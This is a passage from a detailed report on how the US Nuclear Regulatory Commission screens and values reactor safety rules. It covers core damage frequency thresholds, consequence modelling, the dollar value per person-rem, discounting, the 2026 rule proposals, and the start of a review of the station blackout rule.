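Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet these goals. For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In the 1980s, an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, and of dying from cancer about 2 in 1,000. The objectives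 therefore imply limits of roughly

*prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year*

*fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in 1 million per year*

The Commission thought these risks low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, but it did not claim that anything above 0.1 percent would be a significant risk. Because the objectives are ratios, the risk they permit rises and falls with other death rates. Read strictly, they would permit more risk from reactors if fatal drug overdoses, which count as accidents, increased.

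Both objectives limit the risk to an average individual, so a site with 5,000 neighbors has the same limits as one with 500,000. The ACRS pointed this out about the cancer objective in 1985. Its 1980 draft had included limits on total deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. The target for delayed cancer deaths was fewer than two, compared with an estimated 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant generating the same amount. The draft also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The Commission kept societal risk in its qualitative goals but adopted no number for it.

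### How core damage frequency came to stand in for the goals

Checking a proposed rule directly against the two objectives requires a Level 3 risk model, which accounts for weather, population and evacuation. Core damage frequency is much easier to calculate. The ACRS suggested a goal of 1 in 10,000 per year for large-scale fuel melting in its 1980 draft. The NRC used the same figure as a limit on core melts in the 1982 and 1983 versions of its policy, but left it out of the final version.

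The figure came back in 1987, when the ACRS proposed a hierarchy of goals. The qualitative goals were at the top, followed by the two health objectives and then a limit on large releases of 1 in 1 million per year. The lowest level set targets for the plant itself, including a core melt frequency below 1 in 10,000 and less than a one in ten chance that a melt would lead to a large release. In June 1990 the Commission called 1 in 10,000 "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations aimed at preventing accidents. The staff tried for several years to define a large release. In 1993 they concluded that any definition, combined with the limit of 1 in 1 million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on it.

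The benchmark protects the cancer objective only if

*core damage frequency × chance of fatal cancer for a neighbor, given core damage ≤ 2 in 1 million per year*

The NRC staff consider a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 an acceptable substitute for the cancer objective. A reactor at that frequency meets the objective as long as core damage gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer. For prompt deaths, the staff use a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000, which meets the objective if such a release gives the average person within a mile no more than a 5 percent chance of dying promptly.

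Neither number is an official safety goal. In 2000 the Commission approved a staff recommendation to write both into the policy, but in 2001 it declined to issue the revised text, and the policy has not changed since 1986. The NRC describes the core damage figure in Revision 5 as useful but "not a Commission-approved safety goal".

### The screening rule

The staff apply the benchmark to proposed safety improvements for a whole class of reactors, before estimating costs and benefits in detail. They skip this step for backfits to a single plant and for those that fall under the exceptions for compliance and adequate protection.

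The NRC considers a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly substantial. Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the staff also weigh how well the containment would perform. Below 1 in 100,000, the analysis normally stops, unless a senior manager sees a strong engineering or qualitative reason to continue. The NRC set this cutoff at a tenth of the 1-in-10,000 benchmark to give some assurance that problems deserving attention would not be dropped because of weak data or differences between plants.

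These thresholds were already in the 1995 edition of the guidelines, so they do not depend on the unsettled status of Revision 5. A proposal that passes the screening is presumed to increase protection substantially, though the staff are not supposed to base that finding on the screening alone. They must still show that the benefit justifies the cost.

The guidelines use a grid to account for the containment. Its horizontal axis is the conditional containment failure probability. In a pressurized-water reactor, a failure is "early" if it happens before the melting fuel breaks through the reactor vessel or within a few minutes afterwards. In a boiling-water reactor, the period runs until two hours after the fuel breaks through. Analysts may extend the period to four hours to allow for emergency measures.

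| Reduction in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Containment failure probability 0.01 to 0.1 | Containment failure probability 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Proceed to costs and benefits | Proceed with priority |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Managers decide | Proceed to costs and benefits |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | No action | Managers decide |

Multiplying a row by a column gives the frequency of early releases that the proposal would prevent. A reduction of 2 in 100,000 prevents 1 early release per 100,000 years at plants whose containments fail early half of the time, but only 1 per million years at plants where they fail early 5 percent of the time. Under the grid, the proposal goes forward in the first case, and managers decide whether it does in the second. For proposals in the top right box, the staff must also determine whether the problem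 concerns adequate protection or compliance. If it does, the ordinary cost test would not apply.

Revision 5 also has a simpler list that uses core damage frequency alone and differs slightly from the grid. Under the list, a division director decides about every reduction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, but under the grid such a proposal goes forward without that decision if the containment is weak.

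### Where the diesel generators fall

The third power source's risk reduction, 1.03 in 100,000, is 3 percent above the minimum for the middle row. In that row, the staff go on to analyze costs and benefits if the containment failure probability is above one in ten. If it is lower, managers decide whether to continue.

An analyst who left common-cause failure out of the model would get a reduction of 0.49 in 100,000 and put the same equipment in the bottom row. In that row, the proposal needs a manager's support if the containment is weak and is normally dropped if it is strong. The reduction is also 0.49 in 100,000 if the model includes common-cause failure but the third source can fail from the same cause as the generators.

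Much smaller changes have the same effect. In the example, about one generator failure in 30 also disables the other generator. If the fraction were one in 32, the reduction would be 0.99 in 100,000, just below the cutoff, and the proposal would drop a row. No set of incident reports could distinguish the two fractions. Even at one in 30, the true reduction is probably below the cutoff, given the error factor of 10 used earlier, although the mean is above it.

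The NRC tells its staff to discuss such uncertainties before reaching a conclusion, and a sensible manager would treat 0.99 and 1.03 as the same number. But by default, work on a proposal continues if the estimate is above the threshold and stops if it is below, unless someone has a reason to do otherwise.

### How much a single rule can remove

Few proposals can reach the top row at today's plants. The highest core damage frequency from internal events in Revision 5's table of operating reactors is 7.7 in 100,000 per year. Even a rule that prevented all of those accidents would reduce the frequency by less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

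Even the lower cutoff, a reduction of 1 in 100,000, is hard to meet. For a class of plants with an average core damage frequency of 3.9 in 100,000 from internal events, a rule has to eliminate about a quarter of that risk. For a class averaging 2.1 in 100,000, it has to eliminate almost half. At Salem, loss of ventilation contributed about 1.8 in 100,000, and the next largest contributor, loss of offsite power, added 0.81 in 100,000. A repair that addressed only one kind of initiating event could therefore meet the cutoff only if it addressed loss of ventilation. Including external events leaves more risk to remove, if the measure still works during them. At a new AP1000, where the risk is far lower, no measure against internal events could achieve a reduction near the cutoff.

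The NRC reports that internal-events frequencies have fallen significantly since the plant studies of the 1990s. The cutoff has not changed, so it has become harder to meet, though no one decided that it should. This is defensible because safer plants need fewer new rules. But ten improvements that each remove 0.5 in 100,000 could all fail, even though together they might remove as much as 5 in 100,000. For this reason, the NRC tells its staff to consider related issues together, but unrelated problems that arise in different years will usually be considered separately.

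An average across a class of plants can also hide a large risk reduction at a few of them. If a rule would reduce risk by 5 in 100,000 at one plant in ten and by nothing at the others, the average reduction is 0.5 in 100,000. The staff are supposed to flag the unusual plants for separate action, which requires a model detailed enough to identify them.

The grid measures the size of the risk reduction, although the NRC says the purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether the remaining risk is "already acceptably low". A rule that would lower the core damage frequency of a class of plants from 20 to 19.1 in 100,000 falls in the bottom row, even though the starting frequency is twice the benchmark. If a rule lowers the frequency from 3 to 1.5 in 100,000, it falls in the middle row, although those plants were already well below the benchmark. The 1983 trial policy instead called for no further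 cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives, however large the possible improvement.

### Measures that only limit releases

A stronger containment or a filter on its vent does not reduce the frequency of core damage, and the grid has no row for measures that leave that frequency unchanged. The NRC assesses these measures case by case and expects the gap in the grid to have "little overall impact from a practical perspective". Containment venting, which the NRC took up after Fukushima, was a costly measure of this kind.

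Some accidents do not fit the grid either. A containment might fail after the four-hour limit but before everyone nearby has left. *Special Circumstances and Relationship to Other Procedural Requirements*, a draft NRC appendix to Revision 5, adds another example: accidents in the spent fuel pool, where used fuel sits outside the reactor. Rules on whether workers are fit for duty are hard to represent in a risk model. In such cases the analyst has to argue that the criteria do not apply, and managers decide whether to pursue the issue.

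### The case for screening and the case against it

The NRC screens proposals mainly to avoid doing a full regulatory analysis, which can take a year or more, only to find that a proposal would barely improve safety. Screening also gives plant owners some assurance that the NRC will not keep adding small requirements indefinitely. When the staff compared a few past decisions with the 1983 goals, they found the decisions generally consistent, although the result depended on how they applied the goals and handled uncertainty.

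The screening can discard worthwhile proposals because it ignores their cost. The NRC acknowledges this, saying that it means to eliminate some requirements "independently of whether they could be justified" by their net benefit. Suppose a new procedure would lower core damage frequency by 0.5 in 100,000 at fifty plants and cost almost nothing. Its benefit could easily exceed its cost, but under the normal rule the staff would stop before working that out. The screening may also save little effort, since the reduction in core damage frequency is often the hardest number in the analysis to estimate, and the staff need it for the screening anyway.

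The ACRS warned in 1985, when the policy was in draft, that the policy might put too much weight on cost-benefit analysis and too little on defense in depth. In 1986, with the policy still in draft, it added that it found no appropriate guidance on how to include uncertainty in decisions. The committee nevertheless supported using two numerical measures in 1993, core damage frequency and containment failure probability, partly because they would keep a plant from combining excellent core protection with a marginal containment.

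Another objection is that both numerical objectives count only deaths. The Fukushima accident made large areas uninhabitable for years but killed nobody through acute radiation exposure, so the prompt-death objective would count almost none of the harm. NRC staff had noted in 1997, citing Chernobyl, that there was no goal for contaminated land. After Fukushima, they offered the Commission the option of exploring a new policy on property damage, and a majority of the ACRS supported it. In March 2013 the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead. Contaminated land therefore enters the calculation only as a dollar cost, after a proposal has passed the screening.

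These objections are strongest when the numbers are close to a threshold or when the harm falls outside the model. They are weaker for a costly proposal that would reduce risk by 0.01 in 100,000, a kind of case the screening handles well. The guidelines allow some exceptions, because the safety goals are not requirements and the Commission can approve an improvement without strictly following them.

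### Relaxing a requirement

The staff do not use the grid for a proposal to remove a requirement. They must show that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings are large enough to justify the change. They may cite risk studies in support, but there is no maximum increase in core damage frequency comparable to the minimum reduction for a new rule. The backfit rule also does not apply if plant owners can choose whether to use the relaxation. When the staff calculate the savings, they assume that every owner will use it.

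The different treatment makes some changes hard to reverse. Suppose the NRC drops a testing requirement, every plant stops doing the test, and core damage frequency rises by 0.5 in 100,000. If a later Commission wants the test back, it has to impose a backfit. Restoring the test would lower the frequency by the same amount, which is below the cutoff.

Plant owners who ask to change their own license face numerical limits. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, a plant with a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, or a large early release frequency above 1 in 100,000, should propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it unchanged. For other plants, the NRC does not normally consider a change that raises core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000. However, its guidelines for regulatory analysis do not require staff to apply these limits when they relax a rule for all plants.

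### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposals

Relaxations now make up much of the NRC's rulemaking. Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order behind the rewriting of the NRC's rules, directs the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for when it can demand design changes after construction has begun. It also calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". These data-backed thresholds would sort accidents by how closely a designer has to analyze them, but they would not define how large a reduction in risk is substantial.

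*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the July 2026 proposal, carries out these parts of the order. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, $1.26 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, or $802 million at 7 percent. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the press release (NRC, 2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

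Section 50.59 lets an owner alter a plant without NRC approval if the change meets several conditions, including that it causes no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. One part of the proposal would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change meets this condition. The error that pushed the third power source over the threshold could then help justify removing equipment instead of adding it. If an owner's model omits a shared weakness, removing one of several backups can look almost harmless.

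Another part would relax the preference for sites with few people nearby. The NRC could accept a more populated site if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. Core damage frequency and the two numerical safety objectives don't depend on how many people live near a plant, so they would help little in that assessment.

The July proposal would also set thresholds for changes that the NRC imposes on reactors whose licenses refer to a certified design or a manufacturing license, under Parts 52 and 53 of the regulations. Nearly all operating reactors have older licenses under Part 50, where section 50.109 governs new requirements. A separate proposal of September 2026 seems more likely to affect those plants. It would update how the NRC "establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*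 (2026), on the trade site ISSSource. The backfit rule covers this subject, so the two findings could change if the proposal becomes final. Until then, the test of a substantial increase and its cutoff of 1 in 100,000 continue to apply.

By early September the NRC had nearly finished proposing rules under the order, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Finalizing them is taking longer. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported that in late October the agency completed its rule on reactor designs tested by other federal departments, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The July proposal was therefore not yet final, and its final version is due about three months after the order's deadline.

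In November the NRC announced a rule that narrows the ACRS's role by concentrating its reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee has also been one of the reviewers of the NRC's regulatory analyses. If it reviews fewer of them, the calculations that determine whether a proposal meets a threshold will get less independent checking.

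## Consequence models: turning fewer accidents into averted harm and dollars

A proposal that passes the screening must still meet the backfit rule's second test, which requires the gain in safety to justify the cost. In the running example, a third power source lowers a plant's core damage frequency by about 1 in 100,000 per year. To compare that reduction with the price of the equipment, the NRC staff estimate how much harm each accident would do and put a dollar value on it.

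In Revision 5 of its guidelines, the NRC lists four benefits that analysts commonly calculate: less radiation harm to the public and to workers at the site, and less property damage offsite and onsite. Each is the reduction in accident frequency multiplied by the loss per accident, added up over the plant's remaining life.

### How MACCS estimates a population dose

The staff estimate offsite harm with the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System (MACCS), which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC. It starts where the reactor simulation ends. The analyst enters how much of each radioactive material escapes from the containment, when, at what height and with how much heat. MACCS calculates where the wind carries the material and how much settles on the ground, then adds up the doses people receive from the passing cloud, the air they breathe, contaminated ground and food. The result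 depends heavily on the weather, since the wind may blow toward a city or out to sea. The program therefore repeats the calculation for many weather sequences from local records, and analysts normally use the mean result.

The analyst also has to assume how quickly people evacuate and how much contamination would keep them from going home. A stricter limit on returning lowers the population dose but raises the cost of relocation and cleanup, so taking the dose from one set of assumptions and the property damage from another could badly understate or overstate the total.

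MACCS gives a population dose, in person-rem, for each release category in the plant's risk model. The analyst then calculates

*averted dose per year = sum over release categories of (reduction in frequency × population dose)*

Here is how that might look for the third power source. All of the figures are invented.

| After core damage | Accidents prevented per 100,000 years | Person-rem per accident | Averted person-rem per year |
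|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | 0.5 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Late release | 0.4 | 1 million | 4 |
| Early release | 0.1 | 6 million | 6 |
| All core damage | 1.0 | 1 million on average | 10 |

Early releases make up a tenth of the accidents but contribute 60 percent of the dose. Under NRC guidance, an analyst who has only one figure for the change in accident frequency uses an average dose weighted by the probability of each category, which here is 1 million person-rem.

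A filter on the containment vent needs a different version of the formula because it makes accidents less harmful but not rarer. The analyst multiplies frequency by dose for the plant without the filter and with it, then subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose a plant has 0.4 late releases per 100,000 years, and a filter would cut the dose per release from 1 million to 200,000 person-rem. The filter would avert 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 person-rem per year.

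### Why the count stops at 50 miles

Under Revision 5, analysts base the main estimate on the public's dose and the offsite costs within 50 miles of a reactor. They may also use a longer or shorter distance to test how sensitive the result is.

The 50-mile distance is largely a convention. The NRC's 1975 rule on routine releases from reactors already used the population within 50 miles. A fixed distance makes analyses of different rules easier to compare, and estimates of where the material goes become less reliable farther from the plant. But contamination spreads beyond 50 miles, so the limit tends to understate the benefit of preventing a large release, by an amount that varies with the site and the wind. If 50 million people farther away each received 0.01 rem, they would add 500,000 person-rem, half as much again as the average accident in the example.

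Unlike the screening, the consequence estimate depends heavily on how many people live near the plant. Some American plants have several million people within 50 miles and others only a few hundred thousand, so the same repair can avert ten times as much collective dose at one site as at another.

### What a person-rem is worth

To convert dose into dollars, the staff multiply the value of a statistical life by the chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer these amounts mainly from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs.

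In *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, the NRC staff averaged the values that two other agencies used, which were $9.3 million at the Department of Transportation and $8.7 million at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), both in 2014 dollars. They took the cancer risk from the EPA, which estimates 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. The result was

*$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220 per person-rem*

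which they rounded to $5,200. The Federal Register (2022) carried the notice adopting this value.

The staff now adjust the figure every year for inflation and income. The page NRC's *Regulatory Analysis*, last updated in March 2026, gives $7,300 in 2025 dollars. Since 2014, prices have risen by a factor of 1.3214 and real incomes by a factor of 1.1174. The staff assume that a 10 percent rise in income raises what people will pay for safety by about 5 percent, so they take the square root of the income factor:

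*$9.0 million × 1.3214 × √1.1174 = $12.6 million*

*$12.6 million × 0.00058 = $7,300 per person-rem*

For sensitivity tests, the page also gives a low value of $4,300 and a high value of $10,700, which correspond to a value of a statistical life of $7.4 million and $18.4 million.

Earlier values had less support. In 1975 the Commission had studies with values from $10 to $980 per person-rem. It found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. In 1985 the staff decided that the same $1,000 would cover all offsite losses, including property damage. Ten years later they doubled it to $2,000 and restricted it to health effects, so analysts had to estimate property damage separately. The staff then used $2,000 for about two decades without adjusting it for inflation. The NRC notes that the interim $1,000 also stayed in the regulation on radioactive waste systems, where changing it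 would take a new rule.

The current value covers only fatal cancers. The 1995 value included an allowance for nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects, but the staff removed it because the value of a statistical life applies only to deaths. They planned to value nonfatal cancers separately using quality-adjusted life-years, which measure both how long people live and how healthy they are. Revision 5 cites an Institute of Medicine panel that discouraged converting this measure into dollars. The EPA estimates that radiation causes roughly one nonfatal cancer for each fatal one, so the current value leaves out about half of the cancers.

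The dollar value of a person-rem also doesn't apply to doses high enough to kill someone within weeks, which analysts have to treat case by case. For doses that are above 20 rem but not immediately dangerous, or that people receive very quickly, the staff can raise the estimated cancer risk by half, to 8.7 in 10,000. That would make a person-rem worth about $11,000 today.

### Discounting over the life of the plant

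The third power source would avert 10 person-rem in every year that the plant runs. Economists give less weight to benefits that arrive later, partly because money invested today grows. For a plant that is already operating, the NRC combines all the years into one factor:

*C = (1 − e^(−rt)) / r*

where *r* is the yearly discount rate, *t* is the number of years the plant has left and *e* is about 2.718. Multiplying a yearly benefit by *C* gives its present value, meaning what the whole stream is worth today. Over 20 years, *C* is 10.8 at a rate of 7 percent and 15.0 at 3 percent. Without discounting it would be 20.

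The staff take the rates from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions on regulatory analysis. Revision 5 uses 7 percent for the main estimate and 3 percent as a check. The 2023 version of the circular, no longer in effect, set a standard rate of 2 percent, which would have made *C* about 16.5.

At a 7 percent discount rate, preventing an accident in the twentieth year counts for a quarter as much as preventing the same accident now. The discount applies to cancer deaths as well as to money, which some people find hard to accept. However, the staff value the dose in the year people receive it and do not discount further for the years a cancer takes to develop.

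Discounting also limits how much a longer operating life adds to a repair's calculated benefit. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), one of the NRC's July proposals would allow license renewals of 40 years instead of 20. Doubling a reactor's remaining life from 20 to 40 years doubles the number of accidents a repair is expected to prevent, but it raises the calculated benefit by only 25 percent at a 7 percent discount rate, or 55 percent at 3 percent.

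### Pricing a reduction of 1 in 100,000

The formula for public health is

*benefit = number of reactors × C × dollars per person-rem × averted person-rem per year*

At $7,300 per person-rem, the third power source averts $73,000 of health damage a year. For offsite property the formula is

*benefit = number of reactors × C × reduction in accident frequency × damage per accident*

Suppose the average core damage accident causes $10 billion of damage offsite. Reducing the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000 then averts, on average, $100,000 of damage a year. The $10 billion, like the 1 million person-rem, is an illustration, not an estimate for a real plant.

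| Benefit per reactor over 20 years | 7 percent | 3 percent | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, at $5,200 per person-rem | $0.56 million | $0.78 million | $1.04 million |
| Public health, at $7,300 per person-rem | $0.79 million | $1.10 million | $1.46 million |
| Offsite property | $1.08 million | $1.50 million | $2.00 million |

These figures are small next to the damage from an accident because the repair is unlikely to prevent one. An accident would expose people to a total of 1 million person-rem, causing about 580 cancer deaths, which the NRC would value at $7.3 billion. It would also do $10 billion in property damage. The repair prevents one accident per 100,000 years on average, so it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing one over 20 years.

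Onsite losses are the costs of cleaning up the plant and buying replacement electricity. A worked example in Revision 5 uses a hypothetical 910-megawatt reactor with 24 years left, a 7 percent discount rate and 1993 dollars. The analyst multiplies the reduction in accident frequency by $23 billion, of which $13 billion is for cleanup and $10 billion for replacement power. These amounts are discounted sums over the reactor's remaining life, so they are much larger than the loss from one accident. Dividing the $13 billion by *C* for 24 years gives a cleanup cost of about $1.1 billion, close to the official $975 million for Three Mile Island.

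A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is therefore worth $230,000 in 1993 dollars. Prices have a little more than doubled since then, so the figure is about $500,000 today. It could be higher at a site with several reactors, because an accident at one can also shut down the others. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island did not restart until 1985, and all six reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi closed permanently, including two that the accident had not damaged.

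Preventing harm to workers after an accident adds very little to the benefits. If emergency and cleanup crews would receive 20,000 person-rem after an accident, reducing the chance of that exposure would be worth about $16,000. Workers' exposure during installation can matter more because it is certain. A job that takes 1,000 hours in an area with 0.02 rem per hour exposes workers to a total of 20 person-rem, valued at $146,000, which the analyst subtracts from the benefits. Installing a generator in its own building outside the radioactive area would avoid that exposure.

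At a 7 percent discount rate and the current person-rem value, the third power source is worth about $2.4 million per reactor, or $48 million if twenty similar reactors have to install it. If it cost $10 million per reactor, the rule would fail the cost test, even though the reduction in core damage frequency is just large enough to pass the screening. That result might not be final, because the cost would be about four times the benefit, and the NRC says it would typically rely more on other considerations when the two are close, for example within a factor of five.

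The same assumptions set a low maximum value for safety improvements at existing plants. For a class of reactors with an average core damage frequency of 3.9 in 100,000 per year from internal events, preventing all those accidents for 20 years would be worth about $9 million per reactor. At a new AP1000, it would be worth less than $100,000.

The total also doesn't show who gains. The plant's owner receives most of the onsite benefit and has a reason to protect it even without a rule, while the neighbors receive the health benefit. Revision 5 calls for a breakdown of costs and benefits by group, but the net value combines all the groups.

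### Which inputs matter most

The inputs differ mainly in how large their errors are likely to be. The discount rate matters least in this example. Lowering it from 7 to 3 percent raises the health and offsite property benefits by 40 percent. The person-rem value matters somewhat more, since the NRC's high value is about two and a half times its low one. At a 7 percent discount rate, switching from the low value to the high one raises the health benefit from $0.46 million to $1.15 million, and the total from about $2.0 million to $2.7 million.

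The reduction in accident frequency is far less certain. With the error factor of 10 used earlier, the middle 90 percent of its distribution corresponds to a benefit of about $0.1 million to $9 million per reactor, before allowing for uncertainty about consequences.

Damage per accident may be nearly as uncertain. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima would cost about 13.5 trillion yen (well over $100 billion). That accident involved three reactors, and many core damage accidents would release far less. But if the average accident caused $100 billion of offsite damage instead of $10 billion, the third power source would be worth about $12 million per reactor at 7 percent, enough to justify a price of $10 million. An analyst with limited time would do better to examine the size of the releases and the cost of relocation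 than to refine the value of a person-rem.

### Psychological harm, relocation and contaminated land

After Three Mile Island, the main health effect on people nearby was mental distress, which was strongest among those within 5 miles, families with young children and families who had left the area. Ten years later, people who had lived within 10 miles still worried more than usual about their health, although the accident had released little radiation. Researchers have also found more anxiety, insomnia and alcohol misuse after Fukushima. The NRC accepts that such effects can be costly and tells analysts to consider them, but it has no standard dollar value for them. It expects them to have little influence on most analyses because most rules change risk only slightly.

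That argument is weak. The whole calculation multiplies a small change in risk by a very large loss, and analysts could treat psychological harm the same way if they had an estimate of the loss per accident. If that loss were $5 billion, the third power source would be worth another $0.5 million per reactor.

The total includes only part of the harm from relocation. The cost models behind these analyses include evacuation, temporary housing, lost income and decontamination, but a person-rem value excludes harm caused by the move itself. Japanese authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the 2011 disaster, many of them among older people who had to leave homes or hospitals. The earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of these deaths, but the number is still several times the 580 cancer deaths in the illustration. The health formula would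 count none of the Fukushima deaths because radiation did not cause them.

In its March 2013 decision on economic damage, the Commission affirmed its existing approach to land contamination, according to a later NRC summary. It was responding to an August 2012 staff paper, *Consideration of Economic Consequences Within the NRC's Regulatory Activities* (NRC, 2012). It also told the staff to look for gaps in the existing cost-benefit guidance before writing new guidance, according to *Regulatory Gap Analysis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Regulations* (Satorius, 2014).

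Contaminated land therefore still counts only as a dollar cost. The argument for this approach is that dollars let analysts compare contaminated land with health effects and the cost of the repair, and that a separate limit on contamination could force plants to spend heavily for little gain. But the approach works only if the dollar estimates are complete, and the main estimate leaves out everything beyond 50 miles.

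The improvements the Commission chose instead have come slowly. The staff first completed the new person-rem report in 2016, the NRC issued it in 2022, and Revision 5 is still a draft. Meanwhile, the staff judged proposals prompted by Fukushima using $2,000 per person-rem, sometimes with $4,000 as an alternative. When the value rose to $5,200, they did not propose reopening those decisions, arguing that the figure had been only one of many inputs and that the cost of modifying plants had also risen.

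### The linear no-threshold model

The estimated health benefit depends on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which holds that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Much of the evidence comes from people who received high doses quickly, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. To estimate the risk from low doses, the EPA assumes a straight line and divides the slope by 1.5, because the same dose seems to do less harm when people receive it slowly. The EPA's 90 percent interval for the resulting risk is 2.8 to 10 deaths per 10,000 person-rem.

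Most of the collective dose from an accident may come from small doses to many people. If 5 million people shared the 1 million person-rem in the example, the average would be 0.2 rem each, about a third of an average American's yearly dose. Studies of exposed populations have great difficulty detecting whether doses that small add to the ordinary number of cancers. If doses below some threshold caused no cancer, most of the $0.79 million health benefit could disappear. If low doses were more harmful than the straight line implies, the benefit would be larger.

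Even without any health benefit, the third power source would be worth about $1.6 million per reactor, two-thirds of the original total. This remainder still depends somewhat on the LNT model, because officials consider the cancer risk from low doses when they set the contamination levels at which people must leave or may return. If they rejected the model and let people return sooner, the estimated cost of relocation and cleanup would fall. Onsite losses would change less, and the core damage frequencies that the staff use for screening would not change.

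Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the LNT model and on the rule that exposures be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), describing both as flawed. According to Nuclear News, the NRC's July 2026 proposal on radiation protection would remove the ALARA language from the regulations but keep the existing dose limits, which rest on the LNT model. The limit for the general public is 0.1 rem per year.

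Under ALARA, a plant or hospital already below the dose limits must still reduce exposures where it reasonably can. The proposal would replace this duty with a graded approach that requires stricter measures as doses get closer to the limits. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) quoted Chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the change only removes ambiguity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, though still below the limits. In July, the NRC expected to finish the rule within months.

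The change would have little direct effect on the price of the third power source, because ALARA governs exposures during normal operation and the benefits here come from preventing accidents. It could have more effect on the dose that workers receive while installing equipment. But many plant owners already value a person-rem of worker dose above the NRC's figure, because skilled workers who reach their dose limit can't do radioactive work for a while. That incentive would remain without ALARA.

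Abandoning the LNT model in cost-benefit analysis would have a much larger effect, because the staff would need a new cancer risk estimate to replace 5.8 in 10,000. Under the NRC's current policy, if the EPA adopts a new figure, the staff recommend whether to use it and wait for the Commission's direction.

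## The station blackout rule: the predicted risk reduction and the later review

The third power source in the earlier examples is invented. In 1988 the NRC made the same kind of calculation for a real requirement, the station blackout rule. Twelve years later, its research staff compared the prediction with what had happened at the plants. No earlier NRC rule had gone through this kind of review.

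The rule, section 50.63 of Title 10, requires reactors to keep the core cooled for a set number of hours after losing all alternating-current (AC) power.

### Losing all AC power

When the grid and the diesel generators both fail, the operators still have batteries and a few cooling systems that need no AC power, such as steam-driven pumps. But the batteries eventually run down, the tank that supplies the cooling water empties, and the seals on the main coolant pumps may leak water out of the reactor because nothing is cooling them. The systems that cool the containment usually stop too, so a core melt during a blackout threatens the public more than many other core melts would.

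*Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (Rubin, 1988) describes the record that worried the NRC staff. Through 1983, American plants had lost all offsite power 46 times, or about once every ten site-years. About half of these outages lasted half an hour or less, and the longest lasted almost nine hours. Diesel generators had often failed in tests. A few plants had lost all AC power, but it came back quickly and there were no serious consequences.

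Existing rules required reliable power from the grid and from diesel generators, but did not require a plant to withstand the loss of both. An NRC appeal board had imposed that requirement on one reactor, St. Lucie 2 in Florida. The Commission upheld the decision without extending it to other plants.

### What plants had to do

Each owner first worked out how long the plant should be able to cope with a blackout. NRC guidance gave a time between 2 and 16 hours, depending on how many spare diesels the plant had, how reliable they were, how often the site might lose the grid, and how soon power would probably return. For example, at a typical site, a plant that had two diesels and needed one had to cope for 4 hours if each diesel failed no more than 2.5 percent of the time, and for 8 hours if each failed up to 5 percent of the time.

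The owner then checked whether the batteries, the water supply and the pump seals would last that long, and whether equipment would keep working in rooms without ventilation. Every plant needed procedures and training for a blackout, and a program to keep its diesel generators at least 95 or 97.5 percent reliable. A plant that fell short could install larger batteries, switch off nonessential equipment to make its existing batteries last longer, or add another source of AC power.

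The staff rejected a single coping time for all plants because four hours would have left some plants with a high risk, and eight would have made others spend money for little gain. They also decided against requiring an extra diesel generator or cooling system at the riskiest plants, which would have cost $10 million to $30 million each.

### The prediction

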